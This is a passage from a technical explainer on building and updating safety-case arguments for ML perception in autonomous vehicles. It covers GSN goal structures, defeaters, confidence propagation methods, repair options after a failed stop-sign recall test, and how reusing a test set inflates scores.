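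A team can use a margin only if it has calculated what the higher claim needs. In the lane-centring study, the accuracy threshold of 0.889 has no complete derivation, so nobody can say whether 0.88 would be harmless. Margins on test results can also be small. Version 14 of the stop-sign detector was only seven misses below its limit, and the next retraining could easily use up that margin.

### A recall test that fails in rain

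Suppose the team retrains the stop-sign detector to produce version 15 and tests it separately on dry and rainy roads. The argument now looks like this:

- G1: the detector meets its safety requirements throughout the ODD.
  - G2: it finds at least 95% of stop signs in each listed weather condition.
    - G2.1: it does so on dry roads. In the test, it missed 76 of 2,000 signs.
    - G2.2: it does so in rain. In the test, it missed 90 of 2,000 signs.
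  - G3: it reports a sign in fewer than 1% of frames without one.

In rain, the measured recall is 95.5%, but its 95% lower confidence bound is 94.7%, so the test misses the threshold and G2.2 loses its support. G2 needs both of its sub-goals, so it loses its support too, as do G1 and any claim about the whole car that depends on G1. G2.1 and G3 keep their support, so the engineers know to concentrate on rain.

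The wording of G2 determines how far up the argument the failure on this slice reaches. Across the two tests combined, the detector missed 166 of 4,000 signs, which gives a lower bound on recall of 0.953. If G2 claimed only an average recall of 95%, the combined result could support it, and the failure in rain would undermine G2.2 but not G2.

Suppose the car also carries a map of stop signs, and stops if either the camera or the map reports one. A higher goal, G5, claims that the car learns of at least 95% of stop signs in rain in time to stop. G5 is supported by G2.2 and by a claim that the map contains at least 98% of the signs, and either would be sufficient alone. When the rain test fails, G2.2 loses its support, but the map claim still supports G5, so the failure goes no further up the argument. The argument for G5 is weaker than before, because the safety case no longer has an adequate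 camera claim to cover new signs that are not yet on the map.

This only works if the two supports are independent. If the map supplier found the signs by running the same detector over its own camera footage, a faded sign could be missing from the map for the same reason that the car's camera misses it. Kelly and McDermid recommend supporting a goal with different kinds of evidence, such as formal analysis and testing, or with separate safety mechanisms in the design, but they warn that the protection depends on how independent the supports are.

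### Why the arrows do not show which case applies

In GSN, both arguments look the same, with two solid arrows leading from a goal to two sub-goals. The arrows mean that the sub-goals are sufficient together, but don't show whether either would be sufficient alone.

The working group's text can be read either way on whether a goal needs all of its supports. Its formal definition says that when a goal has two strategies, "both lines of argument are required". However, its guidance gives an example in which a goal rests on claims about the product, the development process and experience in the field. When the field evidence fails, the working group judges that the goal is still valid, with weaker support. GSN has a symbol for choosing one of several supports, a solid diamond with a label such as "1 of 3", but it belongs to reusable argument patterns, and authors normally have to replace it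 with an actual choice before they deliver the argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) lists alternative supports and the dependence between supports among the matters that GSN leaves largely informal.

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building safety cases with stricter rules of inference than GSN. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) recommends treating all the sub-claims in nearly every set as necessary. One reason is that if either of two arguments were enough, a developer could complete the first and leave the second empty, which would defeat the purpose of having two.

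Their other reason concerns redundant systems. For the camera and map, they would want three sub-claims: that the car is safe when only the camera works, when only the map works, and when both work. The third is needed because the two can interfere with each other. For example, the map may still list a sign that the road authority has removed, while the camera correctly detects no sign.

These are good reasons for requiring both arguments when a team first approves a system. They are less convincing after approval, when one argument fails and someone has to decide whether the car can keep driving. A team can serve both purposes by requiring both arguments at approval and stating in advance that one may carry the claim for a limited time. For G5, it would have to add:

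- a strategy stating that either the camera claim or the map claim is sufficient alone;
- a claim that the camera and map do not share data, software or causes of failure;
- a claim that the car behaves safely when they disagree;
- a time limit for restoring the second support after one fails.

Without this information, a program that traces damage must assume that every sub-goal is necessary, so it will sometimes report damage that a second line of evidence has already contained. Assuming that any one sub-goal is enough is more dangerous, because the program would then stop tracing a failure in rain at G2 whenever the dry-road test passed.

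### One dataset under several claims

A claim can lose its support even when no test misses a threshold. Suppose three claims about version 14 rely on the same 2,000 verification images: its recall, the accuracy of the sign positions, and its recall on partly hidden signs. The assurance team then finds that 300 of the images were also in the training data.

All three test reports still show a pass, but none is valid evidence of how the detector performs on unseen signs. In the recall test, it missed 76 of the 2,000 signs. If it missed none of the 300 it had trained on, all 76 misses were among the other 1,700. Its recall on those would then be 95.5%, with a lower bound of 94.6%, so it would no longer meet the threshold.

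A GSN diagram may show these tests as three separate solutions, with nothing to indicate that they share images. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge this limitation with an example in which a fault tree uses failure rates from another analysis. A change to that analysis affects the fault tree, even though the goal structure doesn't link the two. Engineers have to resolve such dependencies in a separate model of how the evidence fits together before they trace damage through the argument.

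For an ML pipeline, the test records can provide that model. If every record contains a hash of the verification data, the engineer can find the three reports by searching for that hash. The engineer then draws a cross over each report and traces the effects up the argument from all three. Two lines of evidence that seemed independent may fail together, as the camera and map would if they used the same detector.

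The cross also has to mark the part of the argument that is at fault. The Assurance Case Working Group warns that it is easy to challenge valid evidence when the fault is in how the argument uses it. The rain report accurately records 90 misses but does not support the claim that cites it, so the cross belongs on the arrow between G2.2 and the report. A cross on the report would suggest that somebody should repeat the test, although the test was sound. The reports based on leaked images, by contrast, are themselves unreliable.

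### Unsupported claims and false claims

A missed threshold does not prove that the claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues give each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. They choose by asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They judge the claim true if the evidence strongly supports it, false if the evidence counts strongly against it, and unsupported otherwise.

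They leave it to engineers to judge what counts as strong. For a recall test, confidence bounds are a practical way to set the limits. The upper bound comes from the same kind of exact calculation as the lower bound. For the claim that the detector finds at least 95% of signs, a test on 2,000 signs gives:

| Signs missed | 95% confidence bounds | Value of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 83 or fewer | Lower bound is at least 0.95 | True |
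| 84 to 116 | 0.95 lies between the bounds | Unsupported |
| 117 or more | Upper bound is below 0.95 | False |

The rain test, with 90 misses, leaves the claim unsupported. A detector with a true recall of 96% satisfies the claim, yet it would miss 84 or more signs in about a third of such tests. A gate should hold the model whether the claim is refuted or only unsupported, but the team's next step differs. After 130 misses, more testing is pointless, and the team has to improve the model or restrict its use. After 90, a larger test might settle the question. If the true recall is 95.5%, the team would need about 11,000 signs for an 80% chance of passing. This should be a new test with a fixed size, because adding signs until the result passes makes a false pass more likely.

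Under the rules of Bloomfield and colleagues, a goal is true if all its sub-claims are true and unsupported otherwise, even if a sub-claim is false. This is because a false sub-claim does not imply that the goal is false. Assuming that it does is an error logicians call denying the antecedent. For example, the aircraft model misses 11% of images, so the claim that it misses at most 10% is false, but the system may still warn pilots often enough.

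The exception is a goal that means nothing more than its sub-claims combined. G2 is the claim that recall is at least 95% in each listed weather condition, so if recall in rain is below 95%, G2 is false too. Software that cannot interpret the wording of G2 cannot detect this, so the author has to mark the relationship. When Bloomfield and colleagues wrote, their software could not yet reason about false claims.

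These distinctions matter most for G1. After the rain test, a manager might read "G1 has failed" as "the detector is unsafe" and order an expensive redesign, or dismiss the result because nobody has shown any danger. "G1 is unsupported" is more accurate. Nobody has established that the detector is safe in rain, and that is enough reason not to release it for rainy roads.

### Recording doubts as defeaters

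Some problems start as a suspicion. A reviewer may notice that all the rain images seem to come from light drizzle, without knowing whether this affects the result. A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt or reject a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by what they attack:

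| Type | Target | Example for recall in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A second test misses 130 of 2,000 signs |
| Undermining | The evidence | Some of the test images were in the training data |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The test covered drizzle, but the claim covers heavy rain |

The terms vary between authors. In its guidance on GSN, the working group uses "undercutting" for any challenge that presents counter-evidence directly.

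Bloomfield and colleagues call a defeater a doubt until someone investigates it. If the investigation confirms the problem, the defeater is sustained, and the team must change the argument or the system. If the concern proves unfounded, the defeater no longer affects the argument, and the team can keep it as a comment for later reviewers. The team may also accept a minor problem as a residual risk, with written reasons.

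Both a doubt and a sustained defeater leave the affected claim unsupported, but they require different work. To resolve the drizzle doubt, the reviewer would check rainfall records for the days the team filmed. If the records show heavy rain on many of those days, the doubt is refuted. If they show only drizzle, G2.2 needs narrower wording or new images.

GSN diagrams show this distinction by using a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross for an element or link that the challenge has defeated. A counter-claim puts its target in doubt, but the challenge is complete only when the counter-claim has its own evidence. The Assurance Case Working Group leaves experts to judge how far a defeat spreads. In one of its examples, the step from two sub-goals to a goal fails. The experts still consider the goal true, so they don't mark it with a cross, but it now has no support and the author has to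 provide some.

Assurance 2.0 is stricter. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), an unresolved defeater leaves its target and every claim above it unsupported. This prevents a team from releasing a system while ignoring a known concern, but it also allows a single vague remark, such as "I think something is missing here", to block a release until someone deals with it.

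Under pressure to release, a team may dismiss doubts too quickly. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore proposes that teams record each defeater's rationale, assumptions and potential impact, and justify any dismissal. For the drizzle doubt, the team would record the assumption that rain on the filming days resembled rain in the ODD. If the company later sells the car in a wetter region, a reviewer can see that the old dismissal no longer holds.

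### OntoGSN

Software can apply some of these rules automatically if the argument is in a form it can process. Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025), in *OntoGSN*, turned the GSN standard into an ontology, a machine-readable description of the kinds of elements in an argument and the relations between them. It includes 58 if-then rules. Two of them, slightly simplified, are:

- If A is an assumption, A is not valid, and B is stated in the context of A, then B is not valid.
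- If A is a solution, A is not true, and B is supported by A, then B is not true.

Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues describe a deliberate asymmetry in which falsehood spreads automatically to related elements but truth does not. This is sensible for a goal that needs several supports, because one failed test is enough to damage the goal, while one successful test can't establish it.

The second rule goes further than Bloomfield and colleagues would. It makes a goal false as soon as one of its solutions is false, even though a faulty report provides little evidence about whether the goal is true. For instance, the leaked images would change "the detector finds 95% of signs" from true to false, when it should be marked unsupported. A further rule makes a goal untrue if one of its solutions is true and another is not, so OntoGSN treats all evidence for a goal as necessary.

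The documentation for version 1.2.1, which Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues updated in January 2026, also departs from the asymmetry. One of its rules makes a goal true if any solution supporting it is true. A goal with one true and one false solution is then both true and false.

Above the first goal, these rules may miss some of the elements that a failure affects. A false goal makes the element above it invalid only if somebody has already marked that element as true. Assumptions have a similar problem, because the rule that passes them down applies only when the receiving element is a goal. In the small safety case, strategy S1 is between G1 and its sub-goals, so it does not receive assumption A1 from G1 and cannot pass it on. If A1 were invalid, the documented rules would mark G1 but not G2 or G3.

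Queries are a more dependable way to find possible damage. The toolkit includes queries that follow support links through any number of levels. For the failed rain test, with the report labelled Sn2, such a query could be:

```
SELECT ?goal WHERE {
  ?goal a gsn:Goal .
  ?goal gsn:supportedBy+ case:Sn2 .
}
```

The plus sign makes the query follow a chain of one or more links. The query returns G2.2, G2 and G1, the goals that Kelly and McDermid's rule would mark. An engineer then decides which of them the failure damages. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues checked the ontology for logical contradictions and asked GSN specialists for comments, but they do not report testing how well it helps engineers find damage.

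OntoGSN also does not check what the statements in an argument mean. One of its sample queries lists the goals affected by a defeater called "Jailbreak", which it finds by searching for that word. The query would miss the same defeater if it were named "prompt attack".

The consequences are more serious for test results. An engineer might mark the rain report as true because it accurately records 90 misses. Under the rule for true solutions, the software would then mark G2.2 as true, although the report shows that the detector missed its threshold. To avoid this, the team has to compare the bound of 0.947 with the required 0.95 before marking the report according to whether it supports the claim.

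## Carrying degrees of confidence through the argument

Suppose an assurance team requires a recall of 0.93 and tests two pedestrian detectors on 1,000 pedestrians each. The first finds 929 and the second finds 500. A deployment gate would block both, even though the first may well be good enough and the second is not. If the team starts by treating every recall from 0 to 1 as equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives a 42% probability that the first detector's true recall is at least 0.93, and a probability of practically zero for the second.

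This kind of probability is a degree of confidence in a claim, whereas a probability such as the 0.93 is part of the claim itself. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are right 19 times out of 20, which justifies 95% confidence in the forecast. In a safety case, confidence in a high-level claim has to come from confidence in the claims below it, and methods differ in how they combine those degrees of confidence.

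### Ten claims held with 95% confidence

Say a goal needs ten sub-claims to be true and the engineers are 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the worst case, no two sub-claims can be false together, so the ten 5% doubts add up to 50% and leave 50% confidence. If the sub-claims are either all true or all false, confidence stays at 95%.

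Assuming the worst case makes less difference to the result when each doubt is small. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies both calculations to a seven-part fragment of an argument about cyberattacks. Under either calculation, each part needed about 99.3% confidence for the fragment to reach 95%.

Whether the doubts are independent matters much more when one claim backs up another. For the car that stops if either its camera or its map reports a stop sign, suppose the engineers are 95% confident in the camera claim and 90% confident in the map claim. If the doubts are independent, the probability that both claims are false is 0.5%. If the camera claim can be false only when the map claim is also false, the probability is 5%, ten times as high.

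### A Bayesian network for two recall tests

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements, with arrows from each statement to those it affects. Each statement has a table of probabilities, and software uses Bayes' theorem to update the statements' probabilities as evidence arrives. Unlike simple multiplication, a network can represent a cause of error shared by two tests.

In an invented example, engineers think it 70% likely that a stop-sign detector meets its recall requirement in rain. A detector that meets the requirement passes the test 80% of the time. One that doesn't meet it passes 5% of the time if the labels are sound and 50% of the time if they are faulty, and there is a 10% chance that they are faulty. A substandard detector therefore passes with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095. If the detector passes, confidence rises to:

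0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.095) = 0.952

The detector then passes a second test on different images. If faults in one set of labels are independent of faults in the other, a substandard detector passes both tests with probability 0.095², or 0.009, and confidence rises to 99.4%. If one annotation team labelled both sets and made the same mistakes in each, that probability is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 0.027, and confidence rises only to 98.2%, which leaves three times as much doubt.

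The safety argument might show only two test reports under one goal. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, point out that software cannot derive a good network from such an argument, because the argument does not contain the dependencies. Someone who knows that the two tests shared an annotation team has to add that dependency.

The tables also need many numbers. A goal with ten true-or-false sub-claims needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. Some methods replace the table with a formula such as the "noisy AND", which needs one weight for each sub-claim and one figure for the doubt that remains when all are true.

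Bloomfield and Rushby's example shows how much one probability can change a result. It concerns a program and its test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. They report that an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time, or 13% if the team first requires a specification that is easy to test. However, the probabilities they print give 14% and 8%. Their results require a bad oracle to pass an incorrect program 86% of the time, but their table has 30%. They describe the inputs as "plucked from the air" and use the network to explore relationships, but a reader who relied on the 33% would be relying on the probability for the bad oracle.

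### Dempster-Shafer belief functions

A single probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by dividing a total of 1 into support for the claim, support for its opposite, and an undecided remainder. Belief in the claim is the support for it, and plausibility is that support plus the undecided remainder. With no evidence, belief is 0 and plausibility is 1.

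Suppose two sources assess the claim that the stop-sign detector meets its requirement in rain:

| Source | Claim true | Claim false | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on rain images | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Review of road trials | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Combined | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Dempster's rule of combination multiplies each entry for one source by each entry for the other. Support for the claim totals 0.73, from pairs in which both entries support it (0.35) or one supports it and the other is undecided (0.28 + 0.10). In the same way, the opposite gets 0.07 and the undecided part 0.08. The remaining 0.12 comes from pairs in which the entries contradict each other. The rule discards this 0.12 and divides the other totals by 0.88, so the combined row no longer shows how much the sources conflict. The rule also assumes that the sources are independent.

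Subjective logic, a related method, can start from test counts. With *r* observations for a claim and *s* against it, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* uses these formulas:

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Finding 19 of 20 signs gives a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.09. Finding 1,900 of 2,000 gives a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of only 0.001. These figures apply to the claim that the detector will find the next sign, not to the claim that its recall is at least 0.95. A detector that found 1,800 of 2,000 signs would get a belief of 0.90, although its recall is almost certainly below 0.95. An engineer who entered recall as confidence in the requirement would therefore record this failure as strong support.

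The paper then carries such opinions through a small argument with three pieces of evidence. Even with complete belief in all three, belief in the top goal is only 0.86, mainly because each step of the argument adds some uncertainty. In a more realistic version, one piece of evidence has a disbelief of 0.3, but disbelief in the top goal is only 0.05 because that evidence supports one of two alternative safety measures. Metrics in an ML pipeline usually use the same dataset or model, and the paper acknowledges that the independence assumption often fails in that case.

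### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Papers that propose a technique for quantifying confidence in an assurance argument usually support it with an example in which the answer looks reasonable. Graydon and Holloway (2016) looked for examples in which it doesn't, in a NASA report titled *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reviewed 12 techniques and found counterexamples for nine. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable for building variants.

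In a counterexample from Graydon and Holloway, a Dempster-Shafer technique rates the evidence that a system's 21 hazards are under control. With good evidence for every hazard, the overall rating is 0.801. They then replace the evidence for one hazard with evidence that strongly suggests it is not under control. Because the evidence for the other 20 hazards is still good, the rating falls only to 0.765, and the argument is still acceptable under the technique.

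They then merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The rating dropped from 0.765 to 0.079, and the technique now rejected the argument. A verdict that depends on how finely an analyst divides hazards is hard to defend, because that choice is partly a matter of taste.

Another counterexample uses a Bayesian network in which a system's safety depends partly on whether the hazard analysis is complete. Reducing confidence in the hazard analysis from 99.9% to 0.1% lowers confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A questionnaire-based technique can give a hazard log the highest rating even if two incompetent engineers wrote and checked it, because the questionnaire covers their independence, their attendance at the workshops and whether information about their competence exists.

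Graydon and Holloway kept the original papers' weights and formulas where they could. Better weights might avoid some of these results, but the papers gave little guidance on choosing them. The papers also rarely stated how much confidence would justify a release, so a result of 80% could be far too low or more than enough. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should base a decision to deploy a critical system on these techniques without strong direct evidence that they work.

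Graydon and Holloway found little such evidence. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. One technique's results differed from the students' judgements about as much as a student's own judgements differed when repeated. Graydon and Holloway suggested testing whether analysts get similar results and whether low confidence predicts accidents. Similar results alone would not show that a technique works, since one that always gave "medium" would be perfectly repeatable. The same caution applies to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which used language models instead of human experts to estimate probabilities, partly for reproducibility.

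Another objection to quantifying confidence is the time it takes. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that an argument with about 350 nodes takes 14 hours to assess with a Bayesian network and 26 hours with a Dempster-Shafer method. These estimates use assumed times, including five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence. Such judgements take 11 of the 14 hours in the Bayesian estimate. A team that retrains its model weekly would have to repeat many of them each time, unless software could set the values from test results.

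### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby answer the critique by giving probability a smaller job. In their method, which *Assurance 2.0* (2020) first set out, engineers assess an argument in three stages:

1. They check the logic. The sub-claims must be enough to establish the claim above them, and a "side claim" states the conditions under which the step is valid, for example that a list of hazards is complete.
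2. They look for defeaters, and either resolve each one or accept it as a residual doubt with negligible risk.
3. If they want a number, they estimate their confidence in the evidence and calculate upwards.

An argument that fails the first two stages never reaches the third. In the example with 21 hazards, engineers would reject the claim about the uncontrolled hazard, so the argument would fail whatever the average confidence. The network with the untrustworthy hazard analysis would fail in the same way. If someone calculated confidence in that argument anyway, the method would multiply the 90% confidence in the combined sub-claims by the 0.1% confidence in the side claim about the hazard analysis, giving 0.09%.

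Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts at every step. They now reserve these calculations for special cases because the result for the top claim was always very low and hardly depended on the shape of the argument. Their new method chooses a formula according to how the sub-claims relate to each other. The table applies the main formulas to three sub-claims held with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

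| Relationship between the sub-claims | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, worst case | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| All necessary, independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each step depends on the ones before | Multiply conditional confidences (0.90, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Average, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Different methods address the same doubt independently | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

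The doubt in the first row is 150 times the doubt in the last, so the choice of formula can affect the result far more than the estimates do. The justification for that choice belongs in the side claim, where a team that uses the last formula has to argue that its methods are independent.

The weighted average is the most questionable formula for a safety case. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a claim covers hazard 1, hazard 2 and all other cases, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10% and confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%, which is a reasonable estimate of how likely the system is to cope with one hazardous event drawn at random according to those weights. But if the claim is that the system copes with all three groups, confidence in it cannot exceed 80%, because the claim is false if any part of it is false.

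Checking the logic first does not remove this problem. Suppose a claim depends on 20 sub-claims all being true, and engineers accept all 20, with 99% confidence in 19 of them and 70% in the last. The equally weighted average is 97.6%, but confidence that all 20 are true is at most 70%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that numbers help to expose such weak claims, which is right if the reader checks the number for each claim and not only the overall figure. Their reply addresses the published counterexamples but includes no experiment showing that engineers' estimates are accurate.

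In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) mark each claim as true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a number. These values are much like the three that Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby use. If the justification for a step is not established, the claim above it becomes uncertain, however good the evidence below. Hafver and colleagues apply this to an ML tool that finds cracks in photographs. The tool finds as many cracks in the test images as human experts do, but the top claim is still uncertain because experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person. Hafver and colleagues give a formula that would turn their rule into probabilities but warn against using it, since the result could look more precise than the knowledge behind it. They have not yet tested the method on real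 cases.

### Assurance 2.0 for a self-driving car

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, apply Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, a system from the British company Wayve in which one neural network does all the driving. They divide the safety case into requirements, verification and post-deployment monitoring, and split these into 15 stages of work. Each stage has claims about people, tools, methods, materials and the working environment. Each piece of evidence has a side claim, called "Measurement", that somebody has checked its quality. For example, the evidence that a test manager is suitable is a CV, and the measurement is a report that compares the CV with a list of required qualifications and experience.

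A complete case has at least 150 parts, and Chen and colleagues publish three portions of it. These contain requirements documents, CVs, monitoring procedures and qualitative checks on each, but no test result for the driving network. Chen and colleagues consider these checks insufficient for complex evidence and leave numerical confidence to future work, so the framework uses the structure of Assurance 2.0 without its probabilities.

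The size of the case suggests how hard it would be to add degrees of confidence. If all 150 parts were necessary and engineers were 99% confident in each, their confidence in the whole case would be 22% with independent doubts and could be zero in the worst case. To guarantee 95% confidence even in the worst case, they would need about 99.97% confidence in each part, and nobody can judge a CV that precisely.

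### Using a graded result in a release decision

Numbers are most useful for deciding what to do next, such as whether a larger test is worth running. If the team again treats all recall values as equally likely before testing, the probability that the stop-sign detector's recall in rain is at least 95% is about 84% after 90 misses out of 2,000 and about 0.1% after 130. NCC Group (2024), in a presentation on Assurance 2.0, likewise says these probabilities are for exploring trade-offs rather than delivering a verdict.

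A number can also show how much of the risk comes from the possibility that the safety case is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give this formula, in which *P* is the confidence in the argument:

risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose a car has one serious accident in 10 million hours if its safety argument is right and one in 10,000 hours if it is wrong. At 95% confidence in the argument, the expected rate is about 5.1 accidents per million hours, roughly 50 times the rate if the argument is right. A manager who saw only "95% confident" might think the work was nearly finished. Making the car ten times safer if the argument is right would barely change the expected rate, but raising confidence to 99% would cut it to about 1.1 per million hours.

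Both verbal and numerical expressions of confidence can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways. They also cite the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

A graded result does most harm when it replaces the individual requirements. Suppose the stop-sign detector misses 130 signs in the rain test, and the team is 99% confident that it meets the requirement on dry roads. If dry roads are weighted 90% and rainy roads 10%, the weighted average confidence is still 89%. But goal G2 requires 95% recall in each weather condition, and the rain result makes that goal almost certainly false. The gate should therefore test each requirement separately and block the release if any fails, whatever the overall confidence.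 If the team also wants a minimum level of confidence, it should set that level before seeing the results.

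## Repairing the argument and keeping its evidence current

In the rain test, version 15 of the stop-sign detector missed 90 of 2,000 signs, which left goal G2.2 (at least 95% recall in rain) unsupported. In Kelly and McDermid's recovery phase, which starts at this point, the team can retrain the model, add a guard around it, remove rain from the operational design domain (ODD), gather more evidence or change the threshold. These repairs differ greatly in how much of the safety case the team must revisit.

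### What each repair reopens

| Repair | What the team has to reopen | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Every test result for the model, including those for dry roads (G2.1) and false alarms (G3) | Always, if the test data can still give a fair result |
| Add a guard | The same test results, because the guard also acts in dry weather, plus new claims about the guard | When the team tests the model and guard together |
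| Narrow the ODD | Context C1 and the claims that inherit it, plus a new claim that the car avoids rain | When the car can recognise rain and respond safely |
| Gather more evidence | Only the evidence for G2.2 and the claims above it | When the claim is unsupported, but not when the evidence shows it to be false |
| Change the threshold | The derivation from the hazard to the 95%, and every claim that relies on it | When the new figure follows from a safety argument that does not use the failed result |

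A guard, such as a safety cage, can cause failures of its own, as SMIRK's anomaly detector did. Retraining the model can also make an existing guard unsuitable, because engineers tuned it to the old model's errors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Adelard, 2021) calls for assessing how a change affects the system's requirements and hazards, and warns that modifying an ML component may require extra protection in the guards.

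Narrowing the ODD leaves the dry-road results intact, but the car now has to detect when it starts to rain. Suppose 10% of driving is in rain and the rain sensor misses 2% of that. The car then spends 0.2% of its driving outside the ODD without detecting it. The calculation by Kläs and colleagues counts all such driving as failures, so this alone would use up the entire permitted probability of 0.002.

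Collecting more evidence is the easiest repair because the model stays the same. But a second test also makes a substandard detector more likely to pass. If its recall is just below the required 95%, it has up to a 5% chance of passing each test and nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one. A team that may want a second test should decide this in advance and run both at 97.5% confidence.

Changing the threshold is the repair most open to abuse. In the aircraft example, the designers would do it acceptably by confirming a sign after fewer detections and counting the additional false alarms. Medical regulation offers a way to prevent abuse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned updates to a medical AI model in advance, under a procedure set out in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The manufacturer's plan describes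 the updates, the tests and the acceptance criteria. In the December 2024 version, the FDA listed failure to meet those criteria as a possible deviation from the plan, and said that deviations would generally make the device illegal to sell. A manufacturer whose update misses its threshold therefore can't lower the threshold and release the update under the same plan.

### How repeated testing inflates the score

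Suppose the team chooses to retrain, and the detector's true recall in rain is 94.5%. In this invented example, retraining never improves this recall. Each new version finds one in 11 of the signs that its predecessor missed and misses one in 189 of the signs that its predecessor found, so the gains and losses cancel out over all the signs on the road.

The team tests every version on the same 2,000 images and keeps it only if it misses fewer signs than the best version so far. The initial version misses 110. A retraining typically fixes about ten misses and causes about ten others, so the total goes up or down by a few signs at random. The team keeps the decreases and discards the increases. A normal approximation gives these averages:

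| Retrainings | Signs missed | Measured recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 96 | 95.2% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 86 | 95.7% | 94.5% |
| 25 | 83 | 95.9% | 94.5% |

The detector passes with up to 83 misses, so after 25 retrainings the team has about an even chance of having approved a detector that does not meet the requirement. The same detector would pass fewer than one in 200 tests on new images. Nobody has trained on the verification images or looked at them. Information about them reaches the team only through the score, which the team uses to choose which version to keep.

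Researchers at the FDA found the same effect with real learning algorithms. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes how they modified and retrained several kinds of model, testing each round on the same fairly small dataset. The measured performance rose well above the true performance.

### Remedies for a worn-out test set

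Using new verification data for every version avoids the problem but is expensive. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate how many labelled examples a team needs if it reuses a test set a fixed number of times. Their formula, slightly rearranged, is:

n = ln(N / δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the permitted error in the score, δ is the permitted probability of a larger error, and *N* is the number of possible models for which the result has to be right. With an error of one percentage point and 99.99% reliability, the requirements are:

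| Use of the test set | *N* | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 46,000 |
| 32 models, developers never learn the results | 32 | 63,000 |
| 32 models, developers learn whether each one passed | 2³² | 157,000 |
| 32 models, new test set for each | 32 | 2 million in total |

Once developers learn the test results, what they build next depends on those results, so allowing for 32 models is not enough. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) also makes this point. A series of 32 "pass" or "fail" answers can form 2³² different sequences, and the test has to be reliable for the models that any of these sequences could lead to. If developers see exact scores, as in the stop-sign example, many more sequences are possible.

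A safety team that stops at the first pass can use fewer labels. Until then, the developers are told only "fail", so there is only one possible sequence of results, and *N* is the number of attempts. The ease.ml/ci software has a setting that requires a new test set after the first pass. For up to 25 attempts on the 2,000 rain images, the team would divide the 5% chance of a false pass by 25 and require each version to miss no more than 72 signs. But a detector with a true recall of 96% would then pass about one time in five, compared with two times in three under the usual limit of 83. The calculation also assumes that the developers learn nothing else, such as that most of the misses were at night.

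This kind of correction can be stricter than necessary because successive versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) developed less strict corrections that account for these shared mistakes.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes another method, Thresholdout, which compares a model's score on the development data with its score on the hidden data. If the two are close, it reports only the development score. Otherwise, it reports the hidden score with random noise added. In the FDA experiment, Thresholdout reduced the inflation but made the reported scores less certain, so it may be of little help to a safety case that needs a tight lower bound.

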